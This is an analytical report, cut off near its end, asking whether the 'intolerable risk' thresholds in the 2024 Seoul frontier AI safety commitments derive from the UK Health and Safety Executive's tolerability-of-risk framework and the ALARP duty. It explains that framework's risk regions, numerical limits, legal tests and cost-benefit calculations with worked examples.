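# How far "intolerable risk" in AI commitments comes from UK tolerability-of-risk doctrine and ALARP

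## Background: the Seoul commitments, British safety law, and what would count as derivation

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models "would be deemed intolerable". The word "intolerable" already had a technical sense in British safety regulation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain, uses a tolerability-of-risk (TOR) framework that sorts risks into unacceptable (or intolerable), tolerable and broadly acceptable. British law also imposes a duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

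The British government co-hosted the Seoul summit, so the companies' promise may derive from the British doctrine. Whether it does, and how much of the doctrine it includes, affects how one reads the promise. Someone who takes "intolerable" in its British sense will expect a duty to keep reducing risk even below the limit, and probably a regulator to check.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary. The UK government announced them with the Republic of Korea on 21 May 2024 (*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*), six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from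 South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, shortly before the next summit in Paris, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

"Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Each company undertakes to publish a frontier safety framework that explains how it assesses severe risks, where its thresholds lie and what it will do when a model gets near one. If no precaution can keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. The text contains no penalty for breaking the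 promise. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the government's announcement but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

Some companies had such policies before Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models, dates the first to September 2023 and counts twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of the other eight signatories as having no framework. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The UK government reported that 27 nations also agreed, at the close of the summit, to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including the risk that AI helps people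 build biological and chemical weapons.

### HSE, ONR and goal-setting law

HSE's remit includes building sites, farms, chemical plants, offshore oil platforms and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It can order a business to stop a dangerous activity and can prosecute. HSE reports that its prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25. Courts can impose prison terms of up to two years and unlimited fines.

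The TOR framework first appeared in HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). An inspectorate within HSE then licensed nuclear sites. A separate body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now does this under the Energy Act 2013. ONR (2026) describes itself as the country's independent statutory regulator for nuclear safety and civil nuclear security, among other duties. It has over 600 staff and oversees 36 licensed sites, according to *Office for Nuclear Regulation*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank. A 2025 official review judged British nuclear regulation overly complex and risk averse, and ONR has committed to helping carry out the review's recommendations.

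Both regulators work mainly with goal-setting law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets out what a dutyholder, the person or organisation that creates the risk, must achieve and leaves the method open. It requires dutyholders to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", the statutory phrase behind ALARP. By contrast, a prescriptive duty, as described in ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for inspectors, may set a definite objective, such as a fixed numerical limit on radiation dose, or dictate the means, such as consulting a named party.

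For a roof repair, a prescriptive rule might set the height of the guard rail in millimetres. A goal-setting duty requires the builder to keep people from falling. The builder then has to decide whether that calls for a rail, a net or doing part of the job from the ground, and be able to defend the choice afterwards.

The usual argument for this arrangement, in HSE's words, is that "those who create risks are best placed to control them". Parliament also doesn't have to rewrite the law for every new technology. When an operator wanted to carry out Great Britain's first test injection of carbon dioxide into a depleted gas field under the North Sea, HSE explained what it expected and inspected the work, and the operator devised its own safety measures. But the dutyholder loses some certainty. A UK government research paper on the two approaches notes that under precise rules a business knows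 in advance what it may and may not do. British regulators restore some of that certainty with guidance on what usually satisfies the duty. A dutyholder may depart from the guidance if it meets the legal duty some other way, and the courts make the final decision in a dispute.

British safety law combines goal-setting with hard limits. Where poor control could do great harm, it adds specific requirements, and some activities need HSE's consent before they start. A nuclear operator needs a licence, to which ONR attaches 36 standard conditions, and must produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe. For radiation and certain toxic substances, HSE described a regime that sets an exposure limit nobody may exceed and requires each employer to keep exposure as far below that limit as is reasonably practicable.

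The Seoul text also sets outcomes and leaves the method to the companies. It goes further by letting them choose the thresholds too, with input from governments "as appropriate". The shared focus on outcomes is weak evidence of derivation by itself, because governments write rules as broad goals in many fields.

### Risk, and four ways of qualifying it

Regulators use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. To state a risk properly, one has to name the event, its probability and how bad the consequences would be. In ordinary speech, "risky" often refers only to severity. In HSE's example, a spectator who calls a steeplechaser's approach to a high fence risky may mean only that a fall would be nasty, not that one is likely. Being struck by lightning is about as severe as a harm can be, but HSE put the yearly chance of dying that way at one in ten million, and people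 sensibly carry on with their lives. Under British law, a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough for the duty to apply, even if no harm has happened yet.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a given person. It depends heavily on who the person is. HSE said it would be meaningless to give the average Briton's chance of dying while hang-gliding as one in twenty million, because almost no Britons hang-glide; the useful figure is the chance for those who do. For someone who lives near a chemical works, the analyst estimates how often each important part of the plant might fail and how much gas would escape, then calculates the dose that would reach someone at that spot, allowing for the weather and time spent indoors. The individual risk is the sum of the chances of death from all the significant failures.

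Societal risk is the yearly chance of an accident that kills many people at once. HSE observed that people take such an accident more seriously than the same number of scattered deaths, partly because it also causes disruption and raises questions about who was responsible. People in Britain kept driving even though road traffic killed more than 5,000 a year when HSE revised its document. A single air crash that killed 500 would be a national catastrophe, and HSE gave its predicted yearly chance as about one in a thousand.

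When more people are exposed to a hazard, societal risk rises even if each person's individual risk stays the same. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion each year, and the explosion would kill everyone in the control room. An operator who is always there runs an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. With a hundred such operators, each still runs that risk, but the expected number of deaths rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 a year. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, use this product of frequency and deaths as a measure of societal risk. As safety consultants, they often found engineers confusing the two measures, for instance by making the limit on individual risk ten times stricter because ten people were exposed. The weapons risks that governments discussed at Seoul threaten many people at once,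 so societal risk is the closer British comparison.

The remaining two terms are inherent risk, which is the risk before anyone takes precautions, and residual risk, which is the risk that remains afterwards. A bottle of bleach in a low, open cupboard poses an inherent risk to a toddler. Locking the cupboard reduces that risk, and the residual risk is mostly the chance that somebody forgets to lock it. An estimate of residual risk is therefore only as good as the evidence that the precaution works in practice. The Seoul commitments depend on this distinction because a company is to go ahead only if it assesses that residual risks would stay below its thresholds.

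### Four grades of derivation

One text can "derive from" another in several senses, and each needs its own evidence. This report uses four grades: explicit citation, borrowed vocabulary, borrowed structure, and independent arrival at a similar idea, which is not derivation.

Explicit citation is the easiest sign of derivation to recognise. In its guide for inspectors, for example, ONR credits the TOR concept to HSE's nuclear document and its expansion to HSE's 2001 *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and lists both as references. For the Seoul commitments, the equivalent would be a footnote to an HSE document, or a statement by one of the drafters that they had worked from one. An official background paper that made the link would be nearly as good. A missing citation is weaker evidence than a present one, because short political texts rarely carry references and their drafters may have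 used a source without naming it.

Borrowed vocabulary means that the drafters took the word from the British doctrine, with or without the ideas behind it. This is harder to establish, since "intolerable" is also an ordinary English word. One sign would be a use that only makes sense in the technical meaning. HSE insists that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", because people put up with a tolerable risk for some benefit and expect somebody to keep it under review and reduce it where possible. A text that observed this distinction, or used "reasonably practicable" alongside "intolerable", would be hard to explain by chance. Another sign would be a documentary record of the word passing from a British safety document into a draft or into the writings of someone who advised on the draft.

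HSE wrote that the use of "tolerable" for industrial risk was new in the 1980s, which gives the usage a traceable British starting point. By 1992, though, HSE was writing that its approach had "attracted world-wide attention", and some industry bodies now use the framework in their own decisions. A drafter could therefore have picked up the word without ever having heard of HSE. Other words were also available. In the announcement of the commitments, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, described the same thresholds as "red lines" beyond which AI development would become "unacceptably dangerous".

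A text can also borrow the doctrine's structure without using its words. The evidence would be three parts that fit together as they do in Britain: an upper limit that no ordinary benefit can override, a lower level at which the regulator stops requiring further reductions, and between them a continuing duty to reduce risk, with the burden on whoever creates it. An upper limit on its own is weak evidence of borrowing, because almost any safety policy needs a point at which the activity stops. A duty to keep spending on safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain is much more unusual, so a copy of it would be strong evidence. Structure also matters most in practice, because a company that adopts only the word takes on none of the obligations.

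Independent arrival is the default explanation, and the other three need evidence that favours them over it. HSE wrote that the main tests in regulating industrial risk are "very similar to those we apply in day to day life". People refuse some dangers outright, ignore others, and take sensible care with the rest, so a group of AI policy staff could have reached the same scheme without help from a nuclear inspectorate. Earlier AI documents that contained the idea and had no visible link to Britain would support this explanation, and the company policies of 2023 are an obvious place to look for them. It would also be supported if the Seoul text resembled the British doctrine only in features that most risk policies share. The drafters had the opportunity to borrow because the British government was co-host, but an official who knew the TOR framework well could still have written "intolerable"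 simply because it was the ordinary word for what they meant.

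## The three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

HSE's documents differ in where the word "intolerable" appears and what it means. HSE developed the TOR framework in stages between 1988 and 2001, changing both the figures and the vocabulary.

### How HSE arrived at the framework

In 1983 a study group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on risk assessment that was largely about calculation. A reviewer for The Independent welcomed the society's later update for going beyond "the narrow focus of the technocrat". The 1983 report influenced HSE's limits only indirectly. An official advisory committee on major hazards quoted it, and HSE drew on that committee's thinking for its 1989 criteria on building near chemical plants. HSE also took data from the report, such as the yearly chance that a hang-glider pilot dies in the sport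 (1 in 670).

The request for limits on "tolerable" risk came from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, completed his report in 1986, and the government published it in 1987. In it he asked HSE for guidelines on "tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power stations. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but the public had too little information to judge. Until then, HSE wrote, people had tended to leave judgments about the size of industrial risks to experts, many of whom believed that the public could not follow the numbers. Chemical engineers also used the word "tolerable". In *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk Criteria for Chemical Processes*, Bulloch wanted criteria that would keep risks to the public within "tolerable levels".

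HSE answered Layfield in February 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. Historians quoted in the University of Reading's *Conference presentations next week* link its publication to public concern about nuclear sites after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The first edition was a discussion document, and in March 1988 the energy secretary told Parliament that the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, would consider comments before forming its own view (Hansard, 1988).

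John Rimington, HSE's director general, chaired the group that wrote the revised edition. *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection* (Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic, 2003) later explained the doctrine to the Dutch government. Under it, a regulator has to fix an upper and a lower boundary, and then drive risks down towards the lower one as far as is reasonable given the cost.

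The 1992 edition followed another inquiry, by Michael Barnes QC, into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point in Somerset. In it, HSE added a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations and dropped a limit it had suggested in 1988 for the country's reactors as a whole.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), usually known as R2P2, extended the framework from nuclear power to every risk that HSE regulates. HSE had circulated a draft in 1999 and received more than 150 responses. R2P2 also added "societal concerns" to the framework alongside individual risk. These include large accidents, unfairness to vulnerable groups and loss of trust in the authorities.

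R2P2 also explained why the regions differ. In the top region, HSE mainly applies a principle of equity, that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In the lower regions, it mainly weighs the costs of a precaution against its benefits. HSE has since archived R2P2 and is moving the framework to web pages. It wrote in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

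### What each region demands

HSE draws the framework as a triangle in which risk increases towards the top. If a risk falls in the unacceptable region, HSE rules the activity out in principle, whatever its benefits. The operator can continue only if it modifies the activity until the risk drops into a lower region, or if it has exceptional reasons beyond profit or a useful product.

An activity in the tolerable region may go ahead if the dutyholder meets certain conditions. The dutyholder must assess the risk using the best scientific evidence, or the best scientific advice where evidence is lacking, and base its precautions on that assessment. It must also keep the residual risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically, because new knowledge or better techniques may make further reduction practicable.

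A residual risk between the two numerical limits of the middle region is tolerable only if society wants the benefit and further reduction is impracticable or grossly disproportionate. Holmes, an HSE official, made this explicit in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a paper from the time of the R2P2 consultation. If a cheap new valve would halve the risk and the operator doesn't fit it, the risk is no longer tolerable, even though its probability hasn't changed.

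HSE regards risks in the broadly acceptable region as insignificant and adequately controlled. In 1992 HSE wrote that the regulator need not ask for further improvement there, provided it was satisfied that the plant would achieve the low level of risk in practice. In 2001 HSE added that dutyholders must still reduce risks wherever this is reasonably practicable. That legal duty covers all three regions. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains the lower boundary as a way to save inspectors' time, and "not a green light for dutyholders to forego ALARP considerations". ONR says that no law requires a risk to be "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable", and it treats tolerability as a policy for directing its attention.

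HSE used two names for risks above the upper boundary, "intolerable" and "unacceptable". In 1992 it called such risks "intolerable" and wrote of a "limit of tolerability", but it also called a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year "unacceptable" for most workers. In 2001 it labelled the top of the triangle the "unacceptable region". It used "intolerable" elsewhere in the same document, in the promise that industry will not be allowed to impose "intolerable risks" on people, in the criterion for large accidents, and in the headings of two boxes about banned activities. HSE also once called the top of the triangle "the intolerable region". Holmes and ONR both label it "unacceptable".

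"Unacceptable" and "intolerable" therefore mean the same thing in HSE's scheme. Someone borrowing from the R2P2 diagram would probably have written "unacceptable", while someone borrowing from the 1992 text or the criterion for large accidents could easily have written "intolerable".

### Why "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable"

HSE distinguished much more strictly between "tolerable" and "acceptable". It wrote that accepting a risk means being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". A regulator who called a risk acceptable would have no obvious ground for asking the operator to lower it. Calling it tolerable lets the regulator permit the activity while still pressing the operator to reduce the risk. It also avoids a choice between "safe" and "not safe", the premise that Holmes says the 1988 document had to move beyond.

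In 2001 HSE clarified that a tolerable risk is one that society as a whole is willing to live with, in the confidence that it is worth taking and properly controlled. Not every person would necessarily agree to have it imposed on them.

HSE relied on the distinction in its reply to Barnes. He had proposed a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 as the limit of *acceptability* for a member of the public, ten times stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE took him to be stating what he needed in order to find one particular station acceptable, rather than what the country should tolerate from every large plant in every industry. It therefore kept its general limit and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could broadly achieve it. Older plants do not necessarily have to meet such a benchmark.

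### The limits and how HSE reached them

For workers, HSE looked at the risks that people in dangerous jobs already ran. The statistics had gaps, but HSE concluded that a risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Faceworkers in mines, roofworkers and offshore oil workers were among those near this level, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers exceeded it. HSE made 1 in 1,000 the dividing line for any substantial category of workers over a large part of a working life, and repeated the figure in 2001.

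HSE set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the limit for workers. Workers know about the risks they run and have some choice about them, while people living near a plant have no choice and include some who are especially susceptible to harm. HSE observed that the public limit happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. R2P2 retained this limit for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

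The lower boundary is a risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 a year for both workers and the public. HSE likened it to picking out one particular grain from a pound of sugar. It is about the risk of electrocution at home, which people know about without changing their behaviour, and HSE pointed out that electricity saves many more lives than it takes. In 2001 HSE compared the boundary with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. A risk at the boundary therefore adds about a ten-thousandth to the risk a person already faces.

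The limit for large accidents comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. After HSE surveyed the installations there and the operators made improvements, HSE put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE used this precedent to set the criterion in R2P2, which treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

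The figure of 50 deaths does not match HSE's earlier account. In 1992 HSE reported that an official committee on the transport of dangerous substances, also starting from Canvey, had set the limit at 500 deaths for the same frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The committee allowed proportionally higher frequencies for accidents with fewer deaths, so an accident with 50 deaths would have been just tolerable at 1 in 500 a year. The R2P2 criterion is ten times stricter, but HSE cited both Canvey and the committee in support of it without mentioning the difference.

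HSE called these four figures, which are not legal rules, "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". They cover only deaths. The accident criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all of one company's chemical units on a site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warned that it might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. ONR has translated the framework into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. Only the upper limits that come from radiation law bind operators, and ONR uses the rest as guidance for its inspectors.

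HSE also admitted that the upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture and related industries, well below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE has also acted on risks below the lower boundary. Gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 members of the public each year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took enforcement action because some of the deaths happened when unscrupulous landlords skipped simple safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at risk.

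### A worked example

Suppose an existing chemical plant exposes its nearest neighbour to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000, or 20 in a million. The limit for the public is 100 in a million and the lower boundary is 1 in a million, so the risk lies in the tolerable region. The operator may continue if it has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. The table changes one detail of this example at a time.

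| Change | Yearly risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stores more gas, and the neighbour's risk rises sixfold | 120 in a million | Unacceptable: the operator must reduce the risk or stop |
| The person facing that higher risk is an employee, not a neighbour | 120 in a million | Tolerable region, because the limit for workers is 1,000 in a million |
| The operator switches to a safer substance, and the original risk falls to a fiftieth | 0.4 in a million | Broadly acceptable |
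| The plant is a new nuclear station with the original risk | 20 in a million | Tolerable region, but above the benchmark of 10 in a million |
| A developer wants to build a housing estate where the neighbour lives | 20 in a million | HSE advises against it, because it uses a planning limit of 10 in a million |

HSE uses cost to justify the last row, which may look inconsistent because people already live there. Refusing permission for new houses is cheap compared with making an existing site safer.

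The plant can also move to a different region while the neighbour's own risk stays the same. Suppose all the original risk comes from one type of gas release, which happens on average once in 4,000 years and kills 8 per cent of the people who live nearby. The neighbour's yearly risk is 0.08 divided by 4,000, which is 1 in 50,000 as before. If 100 people live nearby, a release kills about eight of them, too few for HSE's accident criterion to apply. If 1,000 people live there, a release kills about 80. The risk is then intolerable, because once in 4,000 years is more frequent than HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident of that size.

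### Risks that nobody can quantify

According to Holmes, the three regions apply to all risks, quantifiable or not. But Rimington and colleagues think the doctrine can fully deal with a risk only if someone can estimate it, from a model or from past accidents. HSE's practice shows which parts of the scheme still apply when there is no estimate.

For most toxic substances at work, scientists could not say how likely a given exposure was to cause cancer or asthma. HSE still set an upper boundary, called a maximum exposure limit, and described exposure above it as intolerable. It set each limit at the level that was reasonably practicable in the type of work where exposure was hardest to control. The boundary therefore depended on what employers could achieve, and nobody had to decide what probability of cancer was too high.

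HSE did not attach a probability to the activities it listed as intolerable either. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because it tends to turn straight into vapour, which made exposure very difficult to control. It banned raw lead glazes from potteries because they had poisoned workers and safer glazes had become available. HSE attributed both bans to the lack of any control measure that could be trusted to work in practice. It also described a second ground for bans, which is that the public refuses a risk even though experts consider the controls adequate. One of its few examples was the ban on employing people under 18 in lead smelting. HSE also believed that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood".

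Where the likelihood is very uncertain, HSE gives more weight to the consequences. Holmes gives the example of genetically modified organisms, where HSE assumed that the work carried a very high risk and required strict controls on that basis. Safety software in nuclear reactors raised a similar difficulty, because nobody can test a complex program on every possible combination of inputs. In 1992 HSE thought the lowest failure rate anyone could justifiably claim for such software was about 1 in 10,000 each time it was called on, and it insisted on a simpler, hardwired system as a backup.

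ONR does not use the framework for security decisions. It can estimate risk numerically for many safety problems, but it sees no way to do so for sabotage, because saboteurs act deliberately. It instead bases security decisions on the government's assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and the harm an attack could do.

Without numbers, the conditions attached to each region still make sense, but the framework gives no independent way to tell which region a risk is in, so a regulator or legislature has to decide.

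### When an intolerable risk may continue

HSE never made the upper limit absolute. It gave the example of emergency crews, who may briefly enter the intolerable region to save lives. A ban may also fail to remove a danger that is already widespread. Asbestos, for example, remains in many buildings, and somebody has to remove it before demolition. HSE added that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war.

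Some nuclear facilities, such as old stores full of radioactive material, would remain in the unacceptable region even if work there stopped. ONR allows such a site to continue above the limit only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk further in the short term. It also wants a clear plan to bring the risk down within the shortest reasonably practicable period, and it considers whether to shut down or restrict the activity.

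In these cases, stopping would lead to deaths or leave the danger in place. The exception for "fairly exceptional groups" of workers is harder to defend for that reason. HSE noted that divers and helicopter pilots faced a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year, but some of them do ordinary commercial work.

### Criticism of the bands

The limit for workers is based on the death rate in Britain's most dangerous ordinary jobs. The fact that miners put up with a risk, perhaps because they had no better job, does not show that anyone ought to. Barnes wanted a stricter limit for workers at a nuclear plant, an average risk of death of 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE replied that this average depends on whom the operator counts. Including office staff would lower it without making anyone safer, so HSE kept the figure only as a check for managers.

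HSE also argues more broadly that the limits matter less than they seem to. They came from the activities that are hardest to control, most industries do far better, and societal concerns are often the deciding factor anyway. Rimington and colleagues add that a calculated risk depends on the model used and its assumptions, so numbers should be "contributors" to a decision and not "deciders". These arguments answer the charge of false precision well, but they do not explain why the limit should be 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 3,000. By making them, HSE also concedes that workers get most of their protection from the duty to keep reducing risk.

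A second complaint is about consent. The reviewer in The Independent imagined an oil refinery at the bottom of his garden and objected that risk always involves inequity. HSE had acknowledged this problem with the example of a dam, which endangers the people just below it and benefits others further away. It answered that final judgements belong to the people who bear the risk, and that society should reach them through public discussion, Parliament and the courts. HSE also noted that the French power utility compensated communities near its nuclear stations with cheaper electricity and subsidised amenities.

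This answer provides collective consent, and HSE's definition of "tolerable" requires no more than that. A neighbour who is outvoted still bears the risk, and the stricter limit for the public only partly makes up for that. According to Times Higher Education, scientists at the Royal Society clashed with social scientists who wanted real people's views taken into account in assessing risk. HSE moved some way towards the social scientists' position in 2001, when it included societal concerns alongside individual risk.

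The treatment of large accidents is the weakest part of the scheme. It is based on one decision about one existing industrial area, Canvey, and it counts deaths but not injuries, contaminated land or political upheaval. HSE would have liked to combine these into a "total detriment", but found no agreed way to value them. The transport committee's rule also treated one accident with 500 deaths as no worse than ten accidents with 50 deaths each, although HSE believed that people are more averse to the single disaster. HSE defended the method as a helpful tool "in the absence of much else", and said that the Canvey decision had at least been through Parliament.

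The accident criterion also covers only one activity at a time. If a hundred independent sites each ran at the limit, the chance of an accident with 50 or more deaths somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 50 a year. The transport committee considered a national limit but could not agree on whether any level of total risk was intolerable. HSE had suggested such a limit for nuclear power in 1988, when it wrote that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across all the reactors in a modern programme, would be just tolerable. It dropped the idea in 1992, explaining that nobody knew how risky future designs would be and that the country would in practice decide on new stations one by one. It proposed to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant instead.

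## "Reasonably practicable" and "grossly disproportionate": the duty to keep reducing risk

The duty to keep reducing risk comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which does not define its central phrase, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Judges had already interpreted the phrase in cases about mines and factories. Regulators later quantified it, and since 2025 the British government has been trying to change how nuclear sites apply it.

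### The duty and who has to prove what

Section 2 of the Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3, with the same qualification, requires it to run its business without exposing anyone else to risk, including contractors, customers and neighbours. Breaking either section is a crime, even if nobody comes to harm. In a 1993 case that ONR cites, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees because bacteria in the museum's cooling towers could have reached passers-by, and the prosecution did not have to show that anyone had breathed them in.

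Under Section 40, once the prosecution has shown that there was a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The employer knows its own plant and costs, which an outsider often doesn't. The rule also affects how companies behave long before any trial. No law explicitly requires a document that demonstrates ALARP, according to ONR, but a company that ends up in court will need evidence of what other measures it considered and why it rejected them.

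The test for what is reasonably practicable is older than the Act. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that it could not be expected to shore up every roadway in its mines, and lost. Lord Justice Asquith accepted that "reasonably practicable" meant something narrower than "physically possible", but the owner still had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. It had to do this before any accident, and could refuse the precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

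Asquith's "sacrifice" does not depend on how rich the dutyholder is. ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard, whether or not it can afford a measure, so a small firm that can't pay has to find another way to control the risk or give up the work. ONR's inspectors start by asking what more the dutyholder could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do so.

### The test as a sum

Dutyholders usually answer the second question in words. When they use figures, the test becomes an inequality. A dutyholder may refuse a safety measure only if:

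cost of the measure ÷ value of the risk it would remove > disproportion factor

The analyst values a safety measure's reduction in risk by multiplying the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident by the number of people the accident would kill, the number of years the measure would work, and a sum of money for each death averted. The disproportion factor is the multiple of this value that the measure's cost must exceed to count as grossly disproportionate. A factor of 1 gives an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

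Suppose a measure would remove a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 20 people, at a plant with 25 years left to run. On average, the measure would avert 0.005 deaths over that time (20 × 25 ÷ 100,000). At £2 million per death averted, that benefit is worth £10,000. With a gross disproportion factor of 10, the operator must install the measure unless it costs more than £100,000.

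The courts have never fixed the factor. ONR gives its inspectors figures that John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. The table applies them to the example.

| Who is at risk | Locke's factor | Most the operator must spend in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | up to 3 | £30,000 |
| The public, at low risk | about 2 | £20,000 |
| The public, at higher risk | about 10 | £100,000 |

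The factor rises with the risk, so a dutyholder near the upper limit of tolerability has to spend several times more than one near the bottom to avert the same expected number of deaths. The nuclear industry's scale starts lower than Locke's. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), by the economist who led the government's taskforce on nuclear regulation, reports a factor of 10 at the upper level of ONR's numerical targets and 1 at the lower level. Choosing a factor between those levels is a matter of judgement. If the people in the example each face a total risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, they are in the middle of the tolerable region for the public. An analyst who picked a factor in the middle of the range, say 3, would stop at £30,000.

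An error in the risk estimate can matter just as much. If the true chance of the explosion is 1 in 10,000 a year, the measure is worth £100,000, and at a factor of 10 the operator must spend up to £1 million on it. Nobody can directly measure the frequency of such a rare accident. ONR therefore wants analysts to test how much their answer changes when the inputs change, and it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a complete ALARP argument.

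ONR lets the operator count as costs the price of buying and installing the measure, training, and profit lost while the plant is shut. If the plant was going to shut for maintenance anyway, only the extra days count. ONR usually expects the analyst to count avoided clean-up costs and other avoided economic harm as benefits where an accident would spread beyond the site. If the explosion in the example would also leave a £40 million clean-up bill, the expected saving rises by £10,000, and the ceiling at a factor of 10 doubles to £200,000.

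A safety measure is worth less when the plant has less time left to run. With five years left instead of 25, the measure's value in the explosion example falls to £2,000 and the ceiling to £20,000. An operator could exploit this by announcing that an old plant will close soon and then keeping it open. ONR typically accepts an argument based on a short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocable and no more than about ten years away. Even then, it expects the risk to stay below the upper limit.

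The calculation excludes the benefits of the activity itself. When weighing a safety measure, a nuclear operator can count the electricity its station generates only as its own lost profit, and it cannot count costs that fall on a neighbouring company. When ONR decides whether to allow an activity or take enforcement action, it can consider some matters beyond the operator's compliance, such as risks on other sites. But it believes it has no authority to weigh "keeping the lights on" or the need to cut carbon emissions.

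### Why established good practice settles most cases

Most dutyholders never do this arithmetic. A bakery that buys a dough mixer fits the kind of guard that other bakeries use and the guidance describes, without estimating the yearly chance that somebody loses a hand. Regulators call such a precaution "relevant good practice" and generally treat a dutyholder who follows it as having met the duty. HSE's detailed guidance on ALARP is for its own inspectors, and HSE does not expect the average dutyholder to read it. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* limits that detailed guidance to unusual work for which no good practice exists yet and to activities that could cause a disaster, such as running a petrochemical plant.

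ONR considers a practice "good" if it would reduce the risk to ALARP, which is a lower standard than "best". The law does not require the best available precaution, and inspectors should not normally ask for it. A practice is "relevant" only if it fits the circumstances, so a rule for lifting heavy loads at one reactor may be irrelevant at another with a different layout.

ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved come first, because they have a special legal status. Published regulatory guidance comes next, then standards from industry and international bodies, and finally well-established but unwritten industry practices. But good practice is a regulator's concept that the legislation does not mention, so a dutyholder may still meet the duty in another way.

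The standard also changes over time. ONR expects the operator of an old plant to compare it with modern practice, even if that practice did not exist when the plant was built. Where a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable, the operator should look for a partial one.

Good practice helps least with new technology, because nobody has yet worked out what is good enough. For novel or high-risk activities, ONR treats any existing practice as a starting point and expects the dutyholder to compare options in detail, beginning with the safest. The dutyholder must then justify each step down from that option, which is harder than starting with the cheapest design and deciding which extras to add. ONR also prefers eliminating a hazard, for instance by replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that doesn't burn, to only controlling it.

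### Reverse ALARP arguments

An operator can also use the same comparison to argue for removing a safety measure. Suppose the plant in the example already has the measure, and maintaining it for 25 years would cost £150,000, fifteen times the £10,000 benefit. The operator therefore asks to remove it. Engineers call this a "reverse ALARP" argument because it uses the test to justify an increase in risk.

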